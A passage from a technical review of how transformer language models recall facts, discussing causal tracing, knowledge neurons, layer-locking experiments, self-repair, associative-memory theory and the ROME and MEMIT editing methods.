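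For the third step, the researchers first applied the logit lens to the output of the MLP in layer 10. Both "France" and "Paris" had a probability of zero. But an MLP can change which of two leading tokens ranks first without strongly promoting either. Suppose the state before the MLP scores "France" at 12.0, "Paris" at 11.5 and "the" at 5.0, and the MLP adds −0.6, +0.6 and +2.0 respectively. "Paris" now leads "France" by 12.1 to 11.4, but the logit lens would show "the" as the top token of the MLP's output.

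This weakens the comparison between attention and MLPs in Geva and colleagues' study. They count an extraction event only when the answer is the top token of a sublayer's own output, so the MLP in this example wouldn't count. The 31.3% for MLPs in GPT-2 XL may therefore understate how often they help to decide the answer. The figure for attention may be too low for the same reason, but Lv and colleagues show an actual case for an MLP, and they advise caution when applying the lens to any sublayer's output.

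To isolate the shift, they projected vectors onto the plane defined by the output vectors for "France" and "Paris", which discards everything that affects neither word. In that plane, the cosine similarity with the direction from "France" to "Paris" was 0.361 for the MLP's output and 0.946 for the constant b alone, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

But b is the same for every country in the regression. It can push the state from countries in general towards capitals in general, but it can't contain the fact that France's capital is Paris. Head 8 in layer 9 is a better candidate for that link. When Lv and colleagues read this head's weights much as Geva and colleagues did, they found correct capitals among its top five tokens, and the head still produced some capitals when given only a country's embedding. They call this partial function application. The head that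 passes the argument may therefore also do much of the lookup.

They report the same general steps in GPT-2 medium and large, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2 7B, and on questions about which company developed a product. They also found that the last layer lowers the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads add common words, and its MLP pushes the state towards an average token. Cancelling both effects in GPT-2 small raised the average probability of the correct capital from 5.53% to 25.93%. An account that leaves out such components, as Chughtai and colleagues' shares do, can explain the model's top answer better than its confidence.

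### Can one linear map per relation retrieve the attribute?

The function for a relation might be very simple. A linear decoder has the form

attribute ≈ W · s + b

where s is the enriched state of the subject and the result is a vector that favours the attribute at the output. The matrix W and the vector b belong to the relation and stay the same for all subjects. For capitals, a single W and b would have to turn the state for France into a vector for "Paris" and the state for Japan into one for "Tokyo".

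Hernandez and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach to factual recall. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, cite that study as evidence that a linear map approximates retrieval well for some relations but fails for others. They add that earlier work hadn't identified what distinguishes the two groups.

A linear map processes each part of the state separately and adds up the results, so it can't respond only when two parts are both present. Earlier layers must therefore already have combined "Michael" and "Jordan". Chughtai and colleagues also think that if the model encodes strongly correlated facts in overlapping directions, such as "France" and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, a linear method is unlikely to separate them.

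The success of a linear map on some relations doesn't show that the model uses one, because the researcher constructs the map. Attention heads are plausible candidates because, once the attention weights are fixed, each head applies a linear map to the states it copies, apart from normalisation. Chughtai and colleagues applied the matrices of individual heads directly to enriched subject states. One head in layer 17 of Pythia 2.8B produced "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum and "India" for the Taj Mahal. Another, in layer 21, produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but "fight" for the Colosseum. These heads contain linear maps that retrieve attributes, although each map covers a broader category than one relation.

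### Swapping the subject, the relation and the answer

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, applied the idea of a function to hidden states instead of heads and MLPs. They studied Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (both 2023, 32 layers, numbered from 0). They used causal tracing, but added noise to the subject, the relation or both.

The states fell into three groups. Information about the subject was mainly at the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 14, and information about the relation was mainly at the relation's tokens in layers 0 to 10. Information about the answer was at the last position in layers 15 to 31. The subject and relation information stayed at their own tokens whether the prompt read "The capital of France is" or "Given France, its capital is".

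They then exchanged these states between prompts, using averages of the states from the second prompt. Suppose that the original prompt asks for the capital of France and the other asks for the currency of Japan. The last column gives the range over six relations and both word orders:

| States taken from the second prompt | Expected answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tokyo | 92.4–97.3% |
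| Relation | euro | 92.3–94.9% |
| Subject and relation | yen | 88.5–92.7% |
| Answer | yen | 99.1–100% |

The accuracies are high, but two of the tests are less demanding than they look. The states at "France" in the lowest layers contain little except the word itself, so replacing them is close to changing the word in the prompt. Replacing the answer's states at the last position nearly guarantees the new answer, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The result for relations is more useful. It shows that the model can answer for France using a relation taken from a prompt about Japan, so the states for the relation are largely independent of the subject. But the swaps don't show how heads and MLPs combine the relation with the subject.

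### What a 2026 study found about the relation

The studies by Wang and Xu and by Geva and colleagues used short templates. Popovič and Färber tested whether one can identify the relation from a model's internal activity as it processes ordinary sentences. They used three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 4B, all trained to follow instructions.

The researchers gave each model a sentence with two names removed, such as one about a woman who is the wife of a Bollywood actor and the mother of two people. The model had to fill in the names. Just before it generated the second name, the researchers recorded the outputs of its attention heads and MLPs. They trained a linear classifier on these outputs to decide which of five relations connected the two names, using five examples of each relation. Random guessing would be 20% accurate. The sentences came from the validation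 split of FewRel, a relation classification dataset, which has 700 examples for each of 16 relations.

The classifier was most accurate when it received the output of every head separately (89.7% to 91.1%). It was less accurate with the undivided attention state (75.1% to 86.8%) or the MLP state (80.4% to 86.4%). Adding up the heads seems to blur information that is clearer in individual heads. But part of the advantage may come from the method, because the researchers selected the 3,000 most useful numbers for each relation, and separate heads offer many more numbers to choose from.

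When the classifier received only what each head had copied from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt, which fits the finding that relation information is located at the relation's own tokens. Accuracy was still well above chance, which might mean that what heads copy from a name depends on the relation. But the name alone can also indicate the relation, since a star is more likely to belong to a constellation than to have a child.

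When the classifier had to choose among all 16 relations, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to between 66.8% and 72.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 99.2% for the relation between a star and its constellation but only 39.8% for "part of". Precision was lower for relations with many possible answers and for those whose pairs of names are often connected in other ways, and higher when the classifier could rely on a few heads. Popovič and Färber suggest that several relations between the same two names may overlap in the residual stream, which would make them harder to separate linearly.

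These results are correlations involving a classifier, which can detect information that the model never uses. Popovič and Färber point out that their scores for heads and tokens explain the classifier's decisions, not the model's. The prompt also contains the whole sentence, including words that would normally come after the answer. The study therefore shows where one can read the relation, but not how the relation determines the answer.

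### Which observations separate the accounts

The three accounts of how heads and MLPs produce the answer make different predictions:

| | Selective extraction | Additive mechanisms | Argument passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What heads bring from the subject | The requested attribute | Several attributes | Mainly the subject's name |
| Effect of changing the relation | Heads extract a different attribute | Most subject heads extract the same ones | Other heads or MLPs become active |
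| What MLPs do at the last position | Sometimes add the attribute | Favour all answers of the right type | Turn the name into the answer |

Extraction events don't show which of the first two accounts is right. A head that always raises "basketball" for Michael Jordan will produce an event when the prompt is about his sport, even if the question has no effect on it. Testing whether a head selects requires keeping the subject fixed and changing the relation. Chughtai and colleagues did this and found that most of their subject heads kept extracting the same attributes. This is good evidence that selection is not the main mechanism for simple facts in Pythia 2.8B.

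Blocking the tokens outside the subject cut the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL by more than half, which is Geva and colleagues' strongest evidence for the opposing view. But the rate would also fall if mixed heads lost the part of their output that comes from the relation. In the Michael Jordan example, the relation's tokens contributed more to the score for "basketball" than his name did.

The additive account and argument passing describe MLPs differently, but the results behind both suggest that MLPs promote a type of answer, while attention supplies the information about the particular subject. In Pythia 2.8B, the MLPs raise the scores of various sports by similar amounts for every athlete. In GPT-2 small, the part of the MLP's output that favours capitals is the same for every country.

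The two mechanisms still differ in what arrives first. In GPT-2 small, the country's name is more probable than the capital until layer 10 of 12, but many heads in Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL deliver the attribute directly. A model could easily do both, as head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small seems to. The relation may also matter, because the studies of the two mechanisms used different models and mostly different questions. Comparing the mechanisms properly would require tracing the same subjects through several relations in one model, with prompts that don't state a competing answer.

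## Is a fact held in one layer or spread over many?

Most of the experiments so far point to a range of layers, but one layer or a few neurons within that range could still do the retrieval. The boldest claim of this kind came in 2021, before causal tracing, and was about single neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT-base (2018, 12 layers), which reads text in both directions and fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___".

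They gave each neuron a score for how much it contributes to the correct answer:

score = w · (average slope of p as the neuron's activity rises from 0 to w)

Here w is the neuron's normal activity and p is the probability of the correct answer. The score multiplies a slope by a distance to estimate a change in p, so it is approximately p with the neuron working normally minus p with the neuron switched off. If these are 0.40 and 0.34, the score is about 0.06.

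For each prompt, the researchers kept the neurons whose scores were at least a fifth of the highest score. They then compared an average of about nine wordings of each fact and discarded neurons that appeared for only some wordings, since these might respond to the wording rather than the fact. They did this for 27,738 facts from 34 relations.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, and two facts with different relations shared almost none. Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29%, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active changed the probability by less than 2%.

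The figure of about four neurons is partly a product of the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. They also selected neurons for their effect on the correct answer's probability, so it isn't surprising that switching them off lowers that probability. A 29% drop is also modest, since it takes a probability of 0.40 to 0.28, which often leaves the correct answer in first place.

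Dai and colleagues found neurons in the top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found the middle layers most important. The results may differ because Dai and colleagues examined only the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, while the middle-layer effect occurs at the last subject token. The neurons that Dai and colleagues found may help produce an answer that the model has retrieved elsewhere.

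### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on the grammatical agreement between words like "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT they found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. Switching off the plural neuron made "several" and "multiple" less likely, but also "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but is more common with plurals. The neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

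Changing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the correct and incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which the share of knowledge neuron edits that produced the intended new answer ranged from 1.66% in GPT-J to 47.86% in T5-XL.

In "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?", Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", which they don't consider knowledge. Part of their evidence comes from ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues. After ROME was used to change Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

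The grammar result is a good reason to distrust the search, which was tuned to return two to five neurons for any target, but it doesn't show that MLPs hold no facts. In the Rome example, changing an association in one direction leaves the other direction unchanged, and whether a one-way association counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. The success rates might also be low because several layers can each help to supply an answer, in which case changing four neurons would rarely be enough to replace it.

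### Locking and isolating the subject's state

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process the subject's name before the model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B (2024, 32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (2025, 36 layers), each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token. For example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

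They use two operations, both of which change only the states at the subject's tokens.

Locking copies the subject's state after some layer into every higher layer, so that later layers can't develop it further. The rest of the prompt runs as usual. In the example, layer 9 (counting from 0) is the earliest layer at which the state can be locked and the model still answers "German", so the model needs no more processing of the name after that layer.

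Isolating tests whether a selected set of layers can do the processing alone. The researchers first run the model on "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is" and save the states at his name, which has the same number of tokens as "Angela Merkel". They then run the Merkel prompt again. The first selected layer receives the plain embeddings of "Angela Merkel", and each further selected layer receives the output of the previous one. The layers in between receive the states for Bill Gates. Later words can still attend to the subject in those layers, but the states there favor the answer "English". If the model answers "German" anyway, it doesn't need Merkel's states from the skipped layers.

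The search for a minimal path then works upwards:

1. It tries to skip as many layers as possible from the embeddings. Jumping straight to layer 5 gives "English", so this fails.
2. Jumping to layer 4 gives "German", so layer 4 becomes the first step of the path.
3. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8.
4. The search ends when locking the newest state is enough for the correct answer, or when it reaches layer 9.

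This is a greedy search, meaning that it takes the longest possible jump each time and never goes back to try a shorter one.

### How many layers a fact needs

To look for other routes, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without the upper limit, so that a path could end in any layer. Because the search prefers long jumps, it now tends to find deeper layers. The results for both searches were:

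| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer after which the subject's state suffices (average) | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the first path, counting the embeddings as one step (average) | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends (average) | 13.93 | 18.06 |
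| Length of the alternative path (average) | 9.47 | 10.47 |

For most facts, no single layer was enough for recall. This is the best-supported result, and it is evidence against any account in which one layer retrieves the whole fact.

The claim that paths are non-contiguous is true of Qwen3 8B but much less so of LLaMA 3.1 8B. Excluding the embeddings, the average LLaMA path uses 4.91 of the 5.61 layers available up to its endpoint. Two thirds of LLaMA paths skip no layers, so a typical path is an unbroken run of early layers.

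A necessary layer doesn't have to store any part of the fact. Hochman and colleagues list three things a layer on the path might do: retrieve something from the weights, prepare the state for retrieval, or convert the result into a usable form. Their method can't distinguish between these roles. A layer that joined "Angela" and "Merkel" into one name would be on the path even if it stored nothing about Germany. They conclude that the model distributes the stored knowledge itself over several layers, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it.

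Locking also doesn't show where the model produces the answer. It stops further processing only at the subject's tokens, so the model would pass the test even if the state there only identified Merkel and later steps at the last position supplied "German", as in Lv and colleagues' argument passing. The endpoint therefore may not be the layer where the attribute becomes fully available, which is how Hochman and colleagues interpret it.

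### Later words read more than the final state

The rest of the prompt often needs more than the state at the end of the path. Hochman and colleagues tested this by giving that state to all higher layers and Bill Gates's states to all lower ones. LLaMA then lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56.05%. In those cases, later words must normally pick up something about Merkel from lower layers, before the path is complete.

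The researchers also tested each layer on the path by feeding it the counterfactual state but restoring its correct output. This blocks what later words can read from the layer's input but keeps the result of its processing. At least one layer had to pass information to later words in 50.1% of the first paths in LLaMA and 63.8% in Qwen, and in more than 80% of the alternative paths in both models. In LLaMA, the first paths that needed this were longer, averaging 7.4 steps compared with 4.4 for the others.

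In about 15% of all paths, later words depended on correct information from the subject as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues didn't expect this, since the model should not have worked out the attribute by then. The information used at that stage may just be parts of the name. Either way, in these cases the model doesn't first complete the subject's state and then read from it once.

### How much redundancy the alternative paths show

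The 80% figure includes alternative paths that share some layers with the first path, because any path that isn't identical to the first counts as different. Hybrids, which join the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative one, are better evidence of flexibility. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. Several layers of one path sometimes replaced a single layer of the other.

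The depth of the alternative paths depends on the method. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the skipped layers the most recent state from the path instead of Bill Gates's states. The average path lengths barely changed, but the alternative paths ended on average at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen, about three or four layers later than before. This may be because conflicting information about Gates forces the model to determine the answer in earlier layers.

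Hochman and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because a greedy search misses many combinations and they tried only two upper limits. They also don't know whether the model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in normal runs. The alternative paths could be leftovers from training that work only when someone intervenes. So they show that several sets of layers can do the job, but not that the model normally uses several.

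### The subject's name is rarely readable along the path

Hochman and colleagues rarely found a subject's full name in the hidden states along a path, though some state should reveal it if the model first identified the subject and then looked up facts about it. They tested nearly 2,000 multi-token names per model using Patchscopes, a method that has the model put a hidden state into words. They recovered the full name in 12.9% of the first paths in LLaMA and 9.1% in Qwen. For the alternative paths, the rates were 9.1% and 6.6%, respectively.

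They take the low rates to mean that a model can retrieve an attribute without a separate, detectable step that identifies the subject. But the test requires the model to reproduce every part of the name, and a state could identify one person without making that possible. For example, Patchscopes output identified Diana by her marriage instead of her title. The low rates are therefore better evidence that the state has no readable copy of the name than that the model hasn't identified the subject.

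### Why removing a component understates its role

Redundancy also affects experiments that remove parts of a model. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They compared two measures of a sublayer's importance at the last position. The direct effect is how much the sublayer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the output with values from other prompts and let all later layers respond.

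For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a sublayer was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers changed their outputs in ways that made up for part of the loss. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a sublayer should also disturb the layers that build on it.

McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensated in two ways after they removed an attention layer's output. First, a later attention layer could contribute more, which they call the Hydra effect. In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention sublayer in layer 20. Second, late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lower it less when attention promotes that answer less.

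With invented numbers, the contributions to the score of "Apple" might look like this:

| Source | Normal run | Layer 18 attention removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in layer 18 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Attention in layer 20 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLPs | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Layer 18 contributes 2.0 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, because layer 20 compensates for 0.8 of the loss and the MLPs for another 0.6, together 70%. McGrath and colleagues measured about the same share for attention in the middle layers. A researcher who knew only the drop of 0.6 would conclude that layer 18 matters less than a third as much as it does in the intact model.

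Self-repair is another reason attention knockout can understate how much information the last position normally gets from the subject. But the 70% figure can't be used to correct Geva and colleagues' results, because the two studies used different models and interventions.

### Some of the repair is only arithmetic

Self-repair doesn't always mean the model has a backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads in several model families while the models processed ordinary text. They found repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the correct token's score rose after they removed a head that had supported it.

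Part of the cause is layer normalisation, which divides the final state by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the state shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else changes, the effect on the correct token's score is

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

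Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 · 15 − 1.02 · 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. It falls by less than 0.5 even though no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this mechanism made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They advise against setting an output to zero because this can change the length of the state especially strongly. Geva and colleagues set outputs to zero in their sublayer knockouts, although they did so at the last subject token and measured the attributes rate.

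The compensation that normalisation doesn't explain may reflect how work is divided among the layers. Rushing and Nanda discuss the hypothesis that the current state holds a provisional prediction of the next token, and each layer acts to reduce the error in it. Under this hypothesis, if one head fails to reduce the error, a later head can still correct it. They also mention heads that seem to have no replacement, so the hypothesis can't describe every component.

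### Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other

Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between the vectors from adjacent layers averaged about −0.2. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was there, it should be around zero or positive. When two vectors have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels a fifth of the first.

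The opposition between adjacent layers was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. It was absent at the start of training and developed during pretraining. When the researchers strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly, so the opposition is a response to the earlier layer's output. They suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit.

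GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. The idea that successive layers simply accumulate facts about a subject comes largely from work on GPT-2 XL, so it may describe newer models less well. In Llama 3, when a lens finds a word in the subject's state after one layer, the next layer might partly remove it. But Patrawala and colleagues studied general text rather than factual prompts, and they found fewer corrections for common English words than for numbers, dates and punctuation. They didn't measure how the pattern affects the names of people or places.

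### Storing facts in a weight matrix

Theory can show how much a given part of a transformer could store, which helps to judge whether a model has to spread its facts out. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, started from a single matrix that links inputs to outputs. Each input x has a vector eₓ, and its answer has a vector u₍ₓ₎. The matrix is the sum

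W = Σₓ u₍ₓ₎ eₓᵀ

Multiplying W by an input's vector retrieves the answer. Suppose W links France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, all vectors have length 1, and the vectors for France and Japan have a dot product of 0.1. Then W · e(France) = u(Paris) + 0.1 · u(Tokyo). Paris gets the higher score, and the contribution from Tokyo is noise. Every further fact adds a little more noise, until the correct answer can no longer be distinguished from it.

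There would be no noise if all the input vectors were at right angles, but a space with d dimensions has room for only d such vectors. Nichani and colleagues proved that if each input has a different answer, random vectors allow the matrix to hold a number of associations roughly proportional to d², its number of parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. They proved a similar result for a two-layer MLP.

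They then considered a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP. Its input contains a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens, and it has to output the right answer. The model can answer every question if the number of either attention parameters or MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The architecture therefore allows facts to be stored in either type of sublayer. It doesn't require them to be in MLPs, which Meng and colleagues emphasized, or in attention weights, where Geva and colleagues found some.

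The proof assumes that embeddings are random and fixed, that subjects and relations are single tokens, and that each relation has its own set of answers. Capitals and presidents meet the last condition, but birthplace and place of death don't, since both can be Paris. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist. To study training, Nichani and colleagues analysed a simpler model with a single linear attention head. During training, this model passes through a stage in which its answers depend on the relation but not the subject, so it would give a capital city whichever country it was given.

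### Storing facts in the subject's vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn its embeddings, which allows a different solution. The vector for France could contain one block for its capital, one for its currency and one for its language. The MLP then only selects the block that matches the relation, and stores no facts itself.

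One layer can provably recall facts about N subjects and R relations with an embedding of 6R log N + 1 dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows as R log N. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds a fixed number of dimensions for each relation, whereas a model with fixed random embeddings would need about twice as many attention or MLP parameters. All relations can share the same set of answers.

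| | Associative memory | Geometric storage |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the facts | Attention or MLP weights | Subject embeddings |
| What has to grow | Attention or MLP parameters, roughly as N · R | Embedding dimension and MLP width, as R · log N |
| Embeddings | Random and fixed | Learned |
| Answers | A separate set for each relation | One set for all relations |

The second design doesn't compress the facts. Each of the N subjects needs its own vector, so the embeddings still contain on the order of N · R · log N numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of parameters is similar. The design also makes the restrictive assumptions that the model has one layer, every subject is a single token, and the facts are random pairings without the regularities of real ones.

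Small trained models found this kind of solution. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a model with learned embeddings memorised every fact with 128 dimensions, while one with frozen random embeddings needed 512. When a trained model's MLP was frozen and the subjects were given new vectors that encoded entirely new facts, the MLP retrieved many of these facts, so it had learned to select an answer from the vector. When the embeddings were too small, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject.

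Angela Merkel's name consists of several tokens, so a pretrained model can't keep all its facts about her in one token's embedding, but its early layers could build a vector that holds them at the last token of her name. To look for such a vector, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear map for each relation to turn the subject's state into the output vector of the correct answer. They tested the maps on facts that the models knew, taken from T-REx, a dataset of Wikipedia text matched to a database. At the best layer, the correct token ranked first in 53% to 55% of cases. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 14% to 18% of cases, but the maps' success shows only a correlation between the subject's state and the answer.

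The best layer was about three quarters of the way up in all three models tested on this dataset, including LLaMA 3.1 8B. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues could lock the subject's state after about layer 5 of 32 and still get the right answer. Both results could hold if the early state identifies the subject well enough for the rest of the model to produce the answer, while later layers at the subject's tokens add attributes that a particular answer doesn't need. Applying the linear maps to the earliest states that pass the locking test would help show whether those states already contain the attribute.

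## Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Causal tracing can't show whether the weights of middle MLPs store facts, so Meng and colleagues tested this with their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). If one middle MLP of GPT-2 XL stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, changing the link in that MLP alone should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, however the prompt is worded. The model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

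### An MLP's output matrix as a memory

ROME changes W, the second matrix of an MLP sublayer. It treats W as a linear associative memory that maps many keys to their values with little error. A key k consists of the neuron activities at the last subject token, and its value is the output Wk.

To insert a new key k* with a value v*, they look for the matrix Ŵ that returns exactly v* for k* and otherwise keeps the squared error on the stored pairs as small as possible. The solution is

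Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the gap between the desired value and the value W currently returns. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys, so it describes which directions the memory uses most. Nobody can list the keys a model stored in training, so the researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text. The update has rank one because it is the product of one column and one row, and it can change outputs only along the direction of Λ.

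In two dimensions, let W and C both be the identity matrix, with k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1. The update therefore changes the rows of W from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third column of this table shows the results:

| Key | Output before | Output after, C = identity | Output after, (0.6, 0.8) stored often |
|---|---|---|---|
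| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its output does not change. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so its output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If these keys stood for subjects, the edit would have unintentionally changed the model's output about another subject.

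ROME uses the matrix C to limit this damage for common keys, where it would matter most, but this increases the damage for rare ones. In the last column, the memory also holds nine copies of the key (0.6, 0.8), which gives C the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76). The edit now changes the output for that key much less, but changes the output for (0, 1) more.

### Choosing the key and the value

To get the key for the Space Needle, the researchers run the model on the name preceded by each of 50 random openings, two to ten tokens long, and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the words before the name.

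They use gradient descent to find a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so the model still treats the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

This procedure computes whatever vector makes the later layers produce the new answer, without examining how the model encoded "Seattle". A successful edit therefore shows that the rest of the model can use a fact inserted at this point, but not that the old fact was stored there.

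### What ROME achieved on GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records, changing one fact at a time in GPT-2 XL (2019, 48 layers). In the table below, the first two columns give the share of prompts for which the new attribute became more probable than the true one. The last column gives the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true attribute remained more probable than the new one.

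| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Its output still said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, a mistake it had made before the edit. On GPT-J (2021, 28 layers), ROME reached 99.1% on rewordings and 78.9% on similar subjects.

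The researchers also repeated the edits at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best to rewordings around layer 18 of 48, close to the layers where causal tracing had its largest effects. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation that middle MLPs store the facts and that they had understood how the MLPs do so.

However, this agreement is between averages. Tracing effects and editing scores can both peak in the middle layers on average even if the layer with the strongest tracing effect for a particular fact doesn't predict the best layer for editing that fact.

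### MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers

Using ROME repeatedly damages the model. On GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 facts, but its scores had begun to fall by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads each edit across several MLPs.

They selected the layers by freezing MLP outputs during causal tracing, as in the earlier study. In GPT-J, this weakened the effect of restored states up to about layer 8 of 28, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It works as follows:

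1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a hidden state at the last subject token after layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. The difference from the current state is the change that the six MLPs have to produce together.
2. The MLP in layer 3 gets an update meant to produce a sixth of this change.
3. The researchers run the model again, because the edit has altered the input to all later layers. Layer 4 then gets an update for a fifth of what is still missing, layer 5 for a quarter, and so on up to layer 8, which has to supply the rest.

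If every update works as intended, each layer contributes an equal share. The update to one layer's matrix is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and current outputs. C₀ is a constant, typically 15,000, times the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. The constant sets how strongly the edit preserves the old associations.

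*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, preserving old associations while adding new ones. ROME requires the output to match the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5), which would also halve the side effect on (0.6, 0.8).

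After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts, 88.6% on rewordings and 73.7% on similar subjects. ROME scored about 50% on all three, which is chance level because each score compares two answers. In the larger GPT-NeoX (2022), MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%.

MEMIT's success fits the idea that several middle layers add to the subject's state. But ROME can insert a new fact by editing one layer, and MEMIT can do so by spreading the edit across six, so neither method can show how the original fact was distributed.

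### Comparing individual facts

Hase and colleagues checked whether tracing predicts the best place to edit a given fact. They used ROME on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each one separately at nine different layers between 1 and 28. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before))

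An edit that raises the probability of the new answer from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95. For each fact and layer, they compared this score with the fractional tracing effect from restoring five MLP outputs around the same layer.

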